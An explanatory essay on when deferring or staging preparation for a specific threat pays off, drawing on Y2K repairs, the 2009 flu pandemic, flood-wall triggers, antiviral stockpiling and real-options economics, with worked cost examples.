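# When waiting to prepare for a specific threat paid off or failed: Y2K, pandemic flu, flood defences and AI

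## What it means to defer or stage a defence

Governments and firms often learn that a danger exists well before they know when it will arrive, how large it will be or what form it will take. They can build a defence at once, wait until they know more, or do some of the work now and the rest later. They face this choice in public health, flood control, military planning and computing. It is hardest when a defence works against only one danger, because most of the money is wasted if that danger never comes.

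The time available to prepare varies widely between threats. The Y2K bug arose because programmers stored years as two digits, so a computer could take 2000 for 1900, and its date was never in doubt. Bob Bemer, who wrote much of the programming language COBOL, published a warning in 1971, almost three decades ahead, and another in 1979, according to Time's *The History And The Hype*. The Computer History Museum credits him with being the first to identify the problem in public. The 2009 pandemic flu strain was first detected on 15 April 2009, in a ten-year-old in California, and American flu activity peaked about six months later, in the week ending 24 October, according to *The 2009 H1N1 Pandemic* (2010), a chronology by the CDC, the US public health agency.

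### The terms, tried out on a sea wall

*Threat-specific preparedness* means a defence against one identified danger that is of little use against others, such as a vaccine for a single flu strain or a sea wall. Suppose a coastal town's wall gives acceptable protection until the sea rises another 30 centimetres, and the sea is rising by a centimetre a year. A higher wall would not help the town in a fire or an earthquake, so the council would like to be fairly sure it is needed before paying for it.

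*Lead time* is the time from the decision to build a defence to the moment it protects people. The town needs eight years for design, land purchase and construction. *Warning time* is the time from the first usable sign of a threat to the moment it does serious harm. If the tide gauge shows a clear trend once the sea has risen 5 centimetres, the town has 25 years of warning and a lead time of only eight, so it can wait to build.

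*Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018), a framework for Dutch flood planning, finds the latest safe time to decide by working back from the point at which the present defence stops being good enough and allowing for the lead time. At a centimetre a year, the sea would rise 8 centimetres during the council's eight-year lead time, so the council must decide before the rise reaches 22 centimetres. If it decides today to start building when the gauge reads 20 centimetres, it has chosen *deferral*, deliberately postponing the defence until it knows more. The 20-centimetre mark is its *trigger*, an observation or date, fixed in advance, that starts the next stage.

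*Staging* means doing part of the work now so that the town can finish the rest faster later, or drop it. If the council buys the land and completes the drawings this year, only four years of construction remain, and it can wait until the gauge reads 26 centimetres, instead of 22, before deciding to build. Staging helps more if the sea rises faster than forecast. Suppose it is rising at 2 centimetres a year by the time the gauge reads 20, which leaves five years. A town that has only deferred needs eight years to finish, so it spends three years behind an inadequate wall. A town that staged the work needs four and finishes with a year to spare.

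In the 2009 pandemic, for example, CDC scientists had begun work by 21 April, six days after the first detection, on a virus from which companies could grow vaccine. They sent it to manufacturers before the government had decided whether it wanted a vaccine. Specific and general preparedness also overlapped in this case. American planners had built their scenarios mostly around H5N1, a bird flu, but CDC judged that many of the systems they had set up were useful against the quite different 2009 virus.

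The UK government's *Accounting for adaptive capacity in FCERM options appraisal* (FCERM stands for flood and coastal erosion risk management) contrasts a "precautionary approach", acting as early as possible at a probably high cost, with a "managed adaptive" one that leaves room to adjust. The Environment Agency's *Adapting to Climate Change* (2011) preferred the managed adaptive approach where possible, because using the precautionary approach everywhere would concentrate the money on fewer places. It also said that building the full defence in one go is sometimes the only feasible option.

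### Deferral and neglect

A town that has deferred its flood wall looks the same for years as one that has forgotten about it, because neither is building anything. But the deferring town has a trigger for action, a plan for what to do once it is reached, and an official whose job is to read the gauge.

By that standard, the early history of Y2K was mostly neglect. Thomas (2017), a computing professor who had led Deloitte's Y2K consultancy, argues in the lecture *What Really Happened in Y2K?* that two-digit years made sense in the 1960s, when computer storage was very expensive. Programmers kept using them after storage costs fell, partly for compatibility but mainly because they did not expect their programs to last. Yet a remedy had existed since the late 1950s, when Bemer gave COBOL the means to handle four-digit years for a group of Mormons who wanted to computerise genealogies covering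 more than one century. The Pentagon promised around 1974 to adopt dates that included the century but, according to Time, did nothing.

A plan for deliberate deferral would have been easy to write down. Programs could use two-digit years while storage was expensive, but every new program would have to use four digits after a fixed year. The International Standards Organization adopted a four-digit standard in the 1970s, but the industry didn't change its practice. In May 1995, a survey of 535 British organisations, which Thomas quotes from a parliamentary briefing, found that 70% of computing managers were fully aware of the problem, compared with 15% of senior managers. Only 8% of the organisations had done a full audit.

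A deferral that begins as policy can also become neglect. Australian defence planners long assumed that they would have ten years' warning of a major conventional attack. The government dropped that assumption in its 2020 Defence Strategic Update and concluded that Australia could no longer count on having time to adjust its forces gradually, as quoted in CSIS's *The Clock Is Ticking*. The Parliament of Australia's *Progress on the transformation to an integrated focused force* attributes the change to a strategic environment that had worsened faster than the government expected in 2016. A trade press article, Defence Connect's *Did we really ‘lose’ our 10-year warning time?*, raises the question of whether the country lost those ten years or wasted them. A long warning time is useful only if people are watching for it to start and have work ready to begin when it does.

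### Four combinations, and why they do not settle who was right

The town either raises its wall or waits, and the sea either reaches the danger level or stays below it, so there are four possible outcomes. *Assessing the Capacity of Adaptive Policy Pathways to Adapt on Time* (Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans, 2019) names all four, and the table applies those names to the town.

| | The sea reaches the danger level | The sea stays below it |
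|---|---|---|
| **The town raises the wall** | Timely adaptation: the wall was there when people needed it | Regretful action: the town paid for protection it did not use |
| **The town waits** | Missed adaptation: avoidable damage | No adaptation: the town kept its money and lost nothing |

A trigger is meant to keep a town from building a wall it does not need, or from building a necessary one too late. It cannot do this perfectly because measurements are noisy, and the gauge may reach the trigger value when nothing important has changed. A higher trigger value makes such false alarms less likely but makes the town more likely to build too late. If the indicator is good, some range of trigger values keeps both errors unlikely. If no such range exists because the indicator is poor, Raso and colleagues conclude that planners may do better to build something robust at the outset than to wait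 for a signal they cannot trust. Where to set the trigger is partly a political question, since the people who would pay for the wall are not always the people who would be flooded.

It is tempting to read the table as a marking scheme, with the bad boxes for bad decisions. That is a mistake. Suppose the wall costs $1 million, a flood would cost $2 million, the wall would prevent all of the damage, and the town has one chance to decide. Waiting then has an expected cost of $2 million times the probability of the flood, so building pays only if that probability exceeds one half. A council that had good grounds for putting it at 10% was right to wait. If the sea comes anyway, the council lands in the "missed adaptation" box having made a sound bet. (A chance to decide again later makes waiting better still; economists call that gain option value.)

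People tend to rate the same decision lower when it turns out badly, even when they are told the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both cases. That sample was tiny, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending, and found a large effect of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. The effect was still 0.64 among those who said that outcomes should not count.

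Hindsight bias is a separate error that often accompanies this one. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know an outcome overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. The two errors can compound each other in a review of a failed flood defence, where the flood seems to have been foreseeable and the decision to wait seems bad because the flood happened.

Baron and Hershey accept outcomes as evidence about the quality of a decision in two situations. If nobody knows what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is a reasonable first hint that the decision was bad. And over a run of similar decisions, people can learn the true odds from the results. Pandemics and great floods seldom happen often enough for that. A fairer standard for single cases is what people knew at the time, plus what they could have found out at reasonable cost. Under that standard, a council that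 never installed a gauge can't use its lack of readings as an excuse.

*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, applied roughly that standard. The committee put American spending at about $100 billion and judged it justified by the testimony and research available in 1998 and early 1999, when forecasters expected 2–3% of embedded chips to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 lowered that figure to 0.001%. Nobody had the lower figure when the earlier spending was decided, so it doesn't discredit that spending, but money committed after the tests needs a different justification. The committee was not a neutral judge, because it had spent nearly two years urging people to prepare.

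### The missing counterfactual

When a defence works, nobody sees the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without it. If a town raises its flood wall and the streets stay dry through a bad winter, some residents will say the wall was a waste. This is sometimes called the preparedness paradox.

Y2K is the usual example. John Koskinen, whom President Clinton appointed to oversee the repairs, told Winter in *Separating Hype from Reality* that the only way to be a hero would have been "for half the world to stop" and then for someone to restart it. In the same piece, the economist Michael Mandel worried that people would dismiss the next warning as hype. Thomas thinks this has happened, with people now citing Y2K as a reason to ignore experts on issues such as climate change. He considers that exactly the wrong lesson.

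Koskinen and Thomas have a point that a good defence can look like a false alarm, but their argument is weaker than it sounds. A town stays dry if its flood wall holds, but also if the water never comes near it, so the sellers of a useless wall can claim it worked. Both men had reputations tied to the Y2K repairs, and Thomas grants that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat to some extent.

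Because the absence of trouble afterwards doesn't show whether a defence was needed, the evidence has to come from people in a similar position who did not prepare, or from a deliberate test. In mid-1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one of its assembly plants to 31 December 1999, and the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. The test showed that the fault was real, but not how long engineers would have needed to fix it on the day.

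### Five questions for every case

1. Did people know the date? If they did, they had nothing to gain by waiting for better information about timing, and a trigger was easy to set. A known date can still mislead. Systems that handled expiry dates beyond 2000 were already failing in the early 1990s.

2. Was warning time longer than lead time? If it was, waiting for a sign was at least possible. If not, a defence begun at the first sign would always have come too late, and the real options were to build before any sign or to shorten the lead time by staging.

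3. Did the later defence get cheaper or dearer? Tools improve, which rewards waiting. Builders and programmers also become scarce when everybody starts at once. Y2K planners feared the shortage, yet the cost of repairing a line of code fell.

4. Could anyone undo the harm? One New York video shop's computer billed a customer $91,250 for a hundred years' rental of a film. A shop can cancel a bill like that, so repairing the damage afterwards is a serious strategy. It is no strategy at all for deaths. The question applies to the defence too, because a council cannot get its money back from a finished wall.

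5. Did the next stage have money and an owner? Haasnoot and colleagues want a warning signal to be measurable, timely, reliable and convincing, and they add "institutional connectivity", roughly whether it is tied to an authority that can act on it. These virtues conflict. Sea level gives an earlier and cleaner signal than flood damage does, but damage is more likely to move officials, because preventing it is their job.

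### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic models can estimate the value of waiting under certain assumptions, but they cannot show that those assumptions held. Comparing early and late starters comes closest to showing what would have happened if preparation had begun at a different time, but the two groups are seldom independent. In Y2K, for example, late starters used tools that early starters had paid to develop.

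Memos and minutes from the time are the best guide to what people knew when they made a decision. They do not show whether another choice would have gone better, and officials who expect an inquiry write them with the inquiry in mind.

Outbreak data can show when a disease arrived and whether the defence came before or after it, but case counting tends to break down when cases are most numerous. In the 2009 flu pandemic, CDC published its last tally of individual cases on 23 July, three months before the peak, and later relied on estimates. Trials measure what a drug or vaccine does for the people enrolled in them, but they don't show whether it would reach everyone else in time. Auditors can establish that a stockpile exists, what it cost and when it expires, but not how well its contents would work in an emergency. Monitoring tracks how close an indicator is to its trigger, but it can't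 show whether anyone will respond.

Disaster investigations give the fullest accounts of how defences failed, but they cover a biased sample. Baron and Hershey note that governments do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well, so there is usually no report on a town that waited just as long but did not flood. Voluntary reporting, by contrast, tends to understate failures. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem found that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, had reported no Y2K incidents to the official international website, while reliable news services were describing many.

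## What economic models say about waiting

The council that faced a $1 million wall could decide only once, but most councils can reconsider the next year. In 1974 economists began to put a value on being able to reconsider. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the development of wild land when nobody yet knows what it will be worth if left alone. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

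Suppose the road is worth 10, and the forest in its way will turn out to be worth either 0 or 16, with equal chances. The forest is worth 8 on average, so building now gains 2. If the planners wait a year to find out, they will build only if the forest proves worthless. In that case they gain 9, because the delay costs them 1 in lost traffic. Otherwise they gain nothing, so waiting gains 4.5 on average. The extra 2.5 is the option value. Henry proved more generally that planners who replace an uncertain quantity with its average make irreversible decisions too often, even if they do not mind risk.

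Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same idea to business in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. According to the article *Beyond Puts and Calls*, their idea applies to decisions that are irreversible, can be delayed and have uncertain outcomes. Most business investment fits this description because, as Pindyck (1990) pointed out in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, a firm can seldom recover the money it spends on a factory. The usual rule is to invest if the benefits exceed the costs. McDonald and Siegel (1982) showed in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* that this rule is wrong for such decisions. A firm that invests now gives up the chance to decide later, so the benefits must also cover the value of that chance.

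### Sunk money and permanent harm

In the forest example, only clearing the land is permanent, so waiting is the cautious choice. When preparing for a threat, waiting can also lead to permanent harm. The decision to build a flood defence involves both money that cannot be recovered, which is a reason to wait, and damage that may be impossible to undo, which is a reason to act. Climate economists face the same difficulty, because money spent on cutting pollution cannot be recovered if the damage turns out to be small, but controls imposed later cannot restore a ruined ecosystem.

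Waiting to use a defence can keep it effective. *Investing in antibiotics to alleviate future catastrophic outcomes* estimates the value of having the option to hold a new antibiotic back until a flu pandemic, when it could treat the bacterial infections that often follow flu. Using the drug widely before then would breed resistance, which is slow and costly to reverse, but holding it back would leave patients who need it today without it. If resistance did not build up, holding the drug back would never be worthwhile.

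The result from 1974 also has exceptions. It holds for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to build the road, but may not hold for choices of degree, and a council can usually choose how high to build its flood defences. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the case for flexibility survives in more of these problems than economists had thought, but fails if people are very unwilling to accept less in one period in exchange for more in another. The council therefore can't rely on a general rule of keeping its options open, and has to work out whether flexibility is worthwhile in its own case.

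### A worked example

Suppose a defence costs 100 now or 120 later, in millions of dollars. The threat arrives with probability 0.2, and if it finds the town undefended the loss is 1,000. A council that waits has a probability *q* of getting its warning in time, meaning that the warning time turns out longer than the lead time. On average, waiting costs

0.2 × [120*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*)], which simplifies to 200 − 176*q*.

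Building now costs 100 whatever happens, so waiting is cheaper only if *q* exceeds 100/176, or about 0.57. If *q* is 0.4, waiting costs about 130 and the council should build.

The council may do better to buy the land and finish the drawings first, then wait. If this first stage costs 10 and the shorter lead time raises *q* from 0.4 to 0.8, waiting costs about 59 and the total is about 69, which is 31 less than building now. Building at once becomes the better plan only if the land and drawings cost more than about 41.

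In this example, the price of the later defence matters less than whether the warning comes in time. If the price falls from 120 to 20, the threshold drops only from 0.57 to about 0.51. Even if the later defence were free, waiting would be the better choice only with a *q* above 0.5. The council pays for the later defence only if the threat comes and the warning is in time, but it loses 1,000 if the threat comes without timely warning.

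| Change to the example | Waiting is cheaper if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 0.57 |
| The later price is 20 instead of 120 | 0.51 |
| The loss is 2,000 instead of 1,000 | 0.80 |
| The threat has a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.2 | 0.76 |
| The threat has a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.2 | 0 |

The example also helps distinguish two meanings of "option value" that get confused in this literature. Traeger's *What's the Option?* explains that the 1974 concept measures what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait, while Dixit and Pindyck's measures the net gain from waiting. At a *q* of 0.4, the chance of a warning saves a waiting council about 70 by reducing its expected cost from 200 to 130. Even that large saving doesn't justify waiting, because building costs 100.

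### Antiviral stockpiles as an option

These methods are well suited to antiviral drugs, which treat people who already have flu. A vaccine matched to a new strain takes months to make, so a government that wants protection in the first wave has to stockpile antivirals, which eventually expire.

Lugnér and Postma (2009), in *Investment decisions in influenza pandemic contingency planning*, calculated how likely a pandemic would have to be for the Dutch stockpile of five million doses to be worth its cost. They assumed that treatment within 48 hours halves deaths, and set the limit for a worthwhile purchase at €20,000 per year of life gained. Keeping a mixed stock of powder and ready-made tablets for 30 years would cost about €177 million if no pandemic came. The chance of a pandemic in those 30 years had to exceed 29%, or 11% if they also counted lost production. Three pandemics in the previous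 century implied a 37% chance of exactly one in 30 years, so the stockpile was worth its cost. It was not if only 60% of the sick took the drug instead of 80%, or if half the population fell ill.

That calculation compares a stockpile with no stockpile, so it doesn't show whether the government should buy this year or next. *Investment in antiviral drugs* (Attema, Lugnér and Feenstra, 2010) addresses that question by treating the purchase as a real option, a right to invest in something physical at a time the buyer chooses.

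The uncertain quantity in their model is the hazard rate, roughly the chance that a pandemic begins in a given year if none has begun yet. According to Remák (2015), who reviewed such models in *A real options game approach to health technology assessment*, this rate rises and falls at random in their model. The government watches the rate and at each moment compares the value of buying now with the value of waiting a little longer and then making the best choice available. It waits while the rate is below a critical level and buys once the rate rises above it. In models of this kind, the critical level is higher than the rate at which the stockpile just pays for itself, because the risk may fall again after the government has spent the money.

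The most useful finding from Attema and colleagues is that risk aversion counteracts the tendency to delay buying a stockpile. In most earlier work on real options, risk aversion was a reason to delay, because investing was risky and holding cash was safe. A stockpile works like insurance. Going without it is the gamble, so a cautious government buys sooner. Likewise, in the worked example, a council that treats a loss of 1,000 as if it were 1,500 should wait only if *q* exceeds 0.72, instead of 0.57.

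Attema and colleagues also extended the model to people who do not follow expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. For example, people often give small probabilities too much weight, which would also push a buyer towards acting early. Whether a health ministry should do the same is a separate question. Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the odds, may have a similar effect. Adam Oliver of the London School of Economics suggests it could explain why Britain responded so strongly to swine flu in 2009.

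### Paying for the right to buy later

A government can also buy the option from the manufacturer. *An antiviral insurance plan for pandemics* describes a scheme in which employers paid $6 a year to reserve a ten-day course of the antiviral Relenza and fix its future price. This is close to a pure case of staging, because employers could let the reservation lapse if a better drug appeared or the virus became resistant. Harrington and Hsu (2009) calculated that such schemes raise manufacturers' profits but can either increase or reduce the amount of drugs that organisations stockpile before a pandemic. Presumably some hospitals would reserve a drug instead of buying it, while others would reserve one they would never have bought.

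*Economic Break-Even of Capacity-Reservation Models for Antiviral Pandemic Preparedness in Germany*, a November 2026 conference abstract by Zoellner, Schickle and colleagues, compared reserving capacity with holding a stockpile and with buying only once a pandemic had begun. Over ten years, reservation cost €0.8 billion and the stockpile €2.4 billion. Compared with buying late, reservation saved a net €6.8 billion and the stockpile a net €6.1 billion. These savings depend on a pandemic like the first year of COVID-19 following the ten years of preparation. Reservation would break even if the probability of such a pandemic were about 11%, and the stockpile if it were about 28%. One of the researchers works for Shionogi, a drug company that sells antivirals and so gains from a finding that governments should pay for them in advance.

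The comparison depends on whether the seller can deliver when every customer orders at once. Roche, the maker of Tamiflu, repeatedly warned governments that it probably could not produce large quantities once a pandemic had started, according to *Securing circulation pharmaceutically*, a study of European stockpiling. Even with a timely warning, a country with neither stock nor a reservation might have found nothing to buy.

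### When nobody knows the date

In the worked example, the threat either arrives or does not, and its date makes no difference. For pandemics the date matters a great deal, because economists discount future benefits, counting them for less the further off they are. In *Buy now, saved later?*, Drake, Chalabi and Coker (2013) tested how much discounting affects the case for a stockpile, using Cambodia as a stylised example.

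In one model, Cambodia, with 14.3 million people, adds a million courses of antivirals to the 75,000 it holds, at a cost of $3 million to $15 million. The benefit is measured in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life, and each death counts as 30. With a discount rate *r* and a pandemic *t* years away, the cost of averting one DALY is proportional to (1 + *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>. If the pandemic is 66 years away instead of 14, the cost per DALY is about 5 times higher at a discount rate of 3%, and about 34 times higher at 7%.

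Drake and colleagues found that the cost ranged from $112 to $3,599 per DALY, depending only on which of the gaps between past pandemics they used. They then ran the model 20,000 times with six inputs drawn at random. The median cost was $911 per DALY, just above their illustrative limit for good value of $900, which was Cambodia's income per head. The mean was $28,375. A 1% rise in either the time to the pandemic or the discount rate raised the cost per DALY by slightly more than 2% on average. A 1% change in any of the other inputs, such as the death rate among hospital patients, changed it by about 1%.

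They deliberately gave those other inputs very wide ranges, which made it harder for timing to matter most, but it still did. The result probably understates the effect of timing, because they left out the cost of replacing expired drugs. Yadav's commentary on the study, *Understanding the role of uncertainty in preparing for the unpredictable*, gives antivirals a shelf life of three to five years. A stockpile that has to last until a pandemic 66 years away would need replacing at least a dozen times, so a long wait raises the cost as well as reducing the benefit.

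When future benefits are discounted, not knowing the date of a pandemic strengthens the case for investing in preparation. Yadav concludes that it "significantly dilutes the investment case", which may be true of the politics. Suppose the pandemic is equally likely at any time between 14 and 66 years from now, with an average of 40. At a discount rate of 7%, a life saved in the pandemic is worth on average 0.107 of a life saved today. If the pandemic were certain to come in year 40, the figure would be 0.067. The uncertain date gives a higher figure because the chance of an early pandemic raises the average more than the chance of a late one lowers it. The mean in the Cambodian results is very high because it was calculated by averaging the cost per DALY from each run, so the runs with distant pandemics and high discount rates dominate.

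An unknown date is not a reason to wait either. According to the chapter on the subject in the OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. If a government will know no more in 2035 about the next pandemic than it does today, it should buy drugs now or not at all, unless it expects them to get better or cheaper.

### Weak points in the models

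The probabilities are less certain than they look. Balicer and colleagues (2005), in *Cost-Benefit of Stockpiling Drugs for Influenza Pandemic*, wrote that there had been at least 31 pandemics in 400 years, which is almost eight a century. The study of antibiotics counts roughly three a century over the same period. The two must define a pandemic differently, but the gap between them is more than twofold, and in the worked example halving the probability from 0.2 to 0.1 is enough to remove the case for building now. Modellers also choose how severe a pandemic to assume. Newall and colleagues (2010), in *Cost-effectiveness of Pharmaceutical-based Pandemic Influenza Mitigation Strategies*, found that drugs and vaccines were generally good value, and attributed the strength of that result to assuming that the pandemic would be about as severe as 1918 and would arrive in five years.

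It is safer to calculate how likely a threat would have to be for preparation to be worthwhile than to rely on an estimate of how likely it is. Balicer and colleagues found that a stockpile would save the Israeli economy money as long as pandemics came more often than once in 80 years. A minister can debate whether pandemics are that frequent without claiming to know the true rate.

The worked example also assumes that the defence prevents the whole loss. If it prevented only half, building now would cost 100 plus an expected loss of 100, the same as doing nothing. Gavish and Huppert (2026), in *Transforming pandemic influenza antiviral stockpiling using a capacity-based approach*, tested antivirals under generous conditions, with unlimited supplies and treatment for everyone with symptoms. In the worst American planning scenario, peak demand was still five to nine times the spare hospital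 capacity. The drugs would still save lives, but a council or ministry that counts the full loss as the benefit of its defence will build too soon.

Discounting raises a moral question that the models cannot settle. At 3% a year, if the threat in the worked example is more than about 23 years away, never building is cheaper than building now. The argument for discounting is that money not spent on protection now can treat patients today, or earn a return and buy more protection later. Drake and colleagues give the case against it, which is that individuals prefer benefits soon because they will not live for ever, but a population will still be there. Both arguments have force, and an analyst who reports a result at only one discount rate favours one of them without telling the reader.

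Learning about a threat also takes work. Remák objects that conventional real options models of health decisions assume new information arrives regardless of what decision-makers do, whereas in practice somebody has to pay for the research, and a manufacturer may prefer not to. In the stockpiling model, the government likewise observes changes in the hazard rate without running any surveillance laboratories. Some facts emerge only if people start preparing. When Chrysler set its clocks forward, it found that its security system would lock the gates.

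Finally, the models assume that governments act as soon as the trigger is reached. Suppose the council has paid 10 for its first stage and has a 0.8 chance of a timely warning. The staged plan then beats building at once only if the council acts on at least 78% of its warnings. Even if the council acts on every warning, staging loses its advantage if the gauge has a 32% chance of setting off construction when no threat is coming.

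Officials can have good personal reasons to hesitate. According to a World Bank working paper cited by Glennerster (2024), 60–75% of the delay in COVID-19 vaccine deliveries to low- and middle-income countries occurred because they signed contracts later than rich countries did. Politicians feared accusations of corruption if they paid for a vaccine that failed, and institutions like the World Bank could not lend for a vaccine that did not yet exist.

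## Early and late starters compared in Y2K repairs

Everyone knew when the Y2K problem would arrive, so organisations didn't have to watch for a trigger or estimate the chance of it striking in a given year. They only had to decide how early to start and how much to repair before the deadline. The New York Stock Exchange started in about 1989 and finished in 1996, while Italy's national Y2K committee first met in February 1999. Neither the United States nor Italy had serious trouble at the new year, and people still argue about whether the early starters wasted their money.

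### The fault and the repairs

Most business programs stored a date as six digits, two each for the year, month and day, which works as long as every date falls in the same century. To find the age of a child born in 1995, a program running in 1999 subtracted 95 from 99 and got 4. In 2000 it subtracted 95 from 0. Thomas reports that the payroll software at Berlin's German Opera gave such a child's age as 95, and that the parents lost a family subsidy. Programs also sort dates, and 00 comes before 99, so the newest record in a file could end up where the oldest should be.

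In the 1960s, when data often came on punched cards with 80 columns, leaving the century digits out of four dates saved eight columns, a tenth of the card. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, told Congress in 1998 that he had written programs that did this in the 1960s and 1970s and had been proud of the space he saved. He added that the programs were very poorly documented and that by then he would struggle to follow them.

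The same search uncovered other date faults. Some programmers had used 99 in the year field to mark the last record in a file, so their programs could fail a year early. Others had forgotten that 2000 was a leap year. Many personal computers set their clocks to 1980 when switched on after the new year.

A repair project began with an inventory of every program and device. Staff then worked out which ones used dates, changed or replaced them, tested the result and put it back into service. Many companies could not complete even the inventory. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. Thomas addressed 60 IT directors from a single large British group and found that none was confident they could rebuild the key systems without introducing errors, because programmers had made improvements in private copies and left without documenting them.

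The best remedy was to expand every year to four digits, but that meant changing programs, files and databases together, along with every outside system that exchanged data with them. Some companies bought new systems instead. Windowing, the cheapest of the main remedies, kept two-digit years and added a rule for guessing the century.

### What the United States spent

The Commerce Department estimated American Y2K spending at about $100 billion, and the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem put the federal government's share at $8.5 billion. Other estimates of the American total were higher, at $134 billion from the market research firm International Data Corporation (IDC) and $150–225 billion from the consultancy Gartner.

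Nobody could separate Y2K costs cleanly from ordinary spending on computers. The Commerce Department noted that some firms had only brought forward purchases they would have made anyway, so the totals overstate what the bug cost. But GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999), testimony by Congress's auditors, describes costs that the totals left out. Departments had put off other computer projects, including security improvements, to free people for Y2K work. Nine of the 24 main departments and agencies had not tracked their actual Y2K costs separately.

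The federal estimate of repair costs rose at every quarterly count, from $2.3 billion in February 1997 to $4.7 billion a year later and $8.7 billion in May 1999. The Department of Health and Human Services' first estimate was $91 million and its last was $1.1 billion. Presumably the departments were still discovering how much they had to fix, and couldn't know the total cost until they had finished their inventories.

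The government itself started fairly late. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review written after the event, describes it as slow at first. Only 21% of the systems that departments considered critical were ready in May 1997, compared with 99.9% in December 1999. By the end of September 1998, departments had reported spending less than half of the $8.7 billion.

### What late starters saved

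The main source on late starters is the final report of the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000). The United Nations set up the center in February 1999, with World Bank money, to help national coordinators. In 1996, repairing a line of mainframe code cost an estimated $1 to $2, and forecasters expected a shortage of programmers to push the price above $4 by 1998. Instead, it fell to a few cents because automated tools became very good at finding and correcting dates. At 3 cents a line, repairing an accounting program with 300,000 lines would cost about $9,000, compared with at least $300,000 at the estimated 1996 price.

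The forecasters were right about the shortage. Thomas remembers salaries climbing and retired COBOL programmers returning on high pay. The price per line fell anyway because the tools saved labour faster than wages rose. But the federal estimate for the whole job kept rising over the same years. Departments also had to test their systems and buy new personal computers and network equipment, and tools for repairing COBOL did not reduce those costs.

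Late starters also benefited from what others had learned about equipment. When the work began, nobody knew where power stations, telephone systems, lifts or chemical plants might contain embedded chips (small processors built into machines) that depended on the date. Tests in late 1999 indicated that very few would fail. A British government guide that Thomas cites put the number of embedded systems in the world at about 7 billion. At the 2–3% failure rate that the Senate committee had first heard, 140 to 210 million of them would have been faulty. At the revised rate of 0.001%, the number would have been about 70,000. A manager who first considered the problem in November 1999 could skip most of the checks that an early starter had paid for.

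That average covered large differences between kinds of equipment. The food company Kraft tested 832 of its production-line controllers and found that 83 used dates and that 4% of those, or about three, had a fault. Three in 832 is several hundred times the committee's rate. Kraft treated every controller as critical because it has to destroy any food it cannot be sure was properly cooked, and it could not have known which three were faulty without testing them.

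The Center also compared countries by dividing each one's Y2K spending by its number of telephone lines, a rough substitute for the number of computers, which nobody had counted. Across 50 countries, spending per line ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden, with the United States at about $195 and Italy at $97. Yet the Center saw no significant differences in how countries fared. It attributed the gap in spending partly to dependence on computers, since heavily connected systems are harder to repair, and partly to the savings from starting late.

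This index is a crude measure. Bulgaria probably had much less computing per telephone line in the 1990s than Sweden did. The index also counts only spending in 1999, and many early starters had done much of their work by then. IDC, which supplied the figures, put American spending at $34 billion for 1999, a quarter of the country's $134 billion total. Using the total would raise the American figure from about $195 per telephone line to about $780, so the index probably understates how much more the early starters paid.

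### The case for fix on failure

The Australian economist John Quiggin had argued in the press since 1998 that the threat was exaggerated. In *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004), he made the full case that most of the money was wasted. He thought organisations should have repaired a few critical systems in advance and repaired the rest only if they broke, an approach known as fix on failure.

He started from the fact that software goes wrong all the time, and that organisations have backups, manual procedures and excuses ready for when it does. He reasoned that every leap year since the 1960s must have produced wrong dates somewhere, and that the resulting problems had been too small for anyone to report.

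Quiggin also thought the evidence was decisive by the middle of 1999. Many organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year, and Gartner expected 35% of all failures to occur in 1999 and 65% in 2000, or roughly twice as many. Nobody had reported a failure of a critical system in 1999, so his best estimate for 2000 was also zero, even if all repair work stopped.

Surveys from that year partly support him. ESJ's *The Y2K Bug Has Already Struck En Masse* (1999) put the share of large companies reporting Y2K failures at 72%, up from 55%. But only 2% reported disruption to their business, according to ESJ's *62% of Major Firms Doubt Full Year 2000 Compliance* (1999).

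However, his arithmetic proves less than he claimed. By the usual statistical standard, zero critical failures in 1999 is compatible with an underlying average of up to three, which would imply five or six in 2000. More importantly, large companies had been repairing their systems for years by then. Their experience in 1999 is therefore good evidence about repaired systems, but not about what would have happened without repairs.

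Better evidence would come from places that did little, and Quiggin pointed to Italy, eastern Europe and small businesses. Italy is a weak example because it still spent $97 per telephone line in 1999, half the American figure, and Quiggin himself says that Italians worked on their critical systems. This approach was close to the policy he recommended, and it worked. Eastern Europe spent far less, but according to the Senate committee, many late-starting countries turned their computers' clocks back, ran equipment by hand or kept extra staff on duty over the new year. The lack of trouble in those countries therefore doesn't show that their computers could handle the date.

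Small organisations provide his best evidence. By the middle of February 2000, the contractors that process claims for Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for older people, had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099 from 872 senders. Officials traced most of the claims to doctors, hospitals and other providers that had not upgraded their systems. The contractors sent the claims back.

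President Clinton's Y2K council took a similar view of small firms, though perhaps not as strongly as Quiggin came to believe. In the passage he quoted in 2004, the council said that most Y2K problems could be fixed without inconveniencing anyone. His 25th-anniversary essay, *Y2K*, says the council concluded that fix on failure was the right approach for small businesses. The council didn't say that in the passage, although it is a fair inference.

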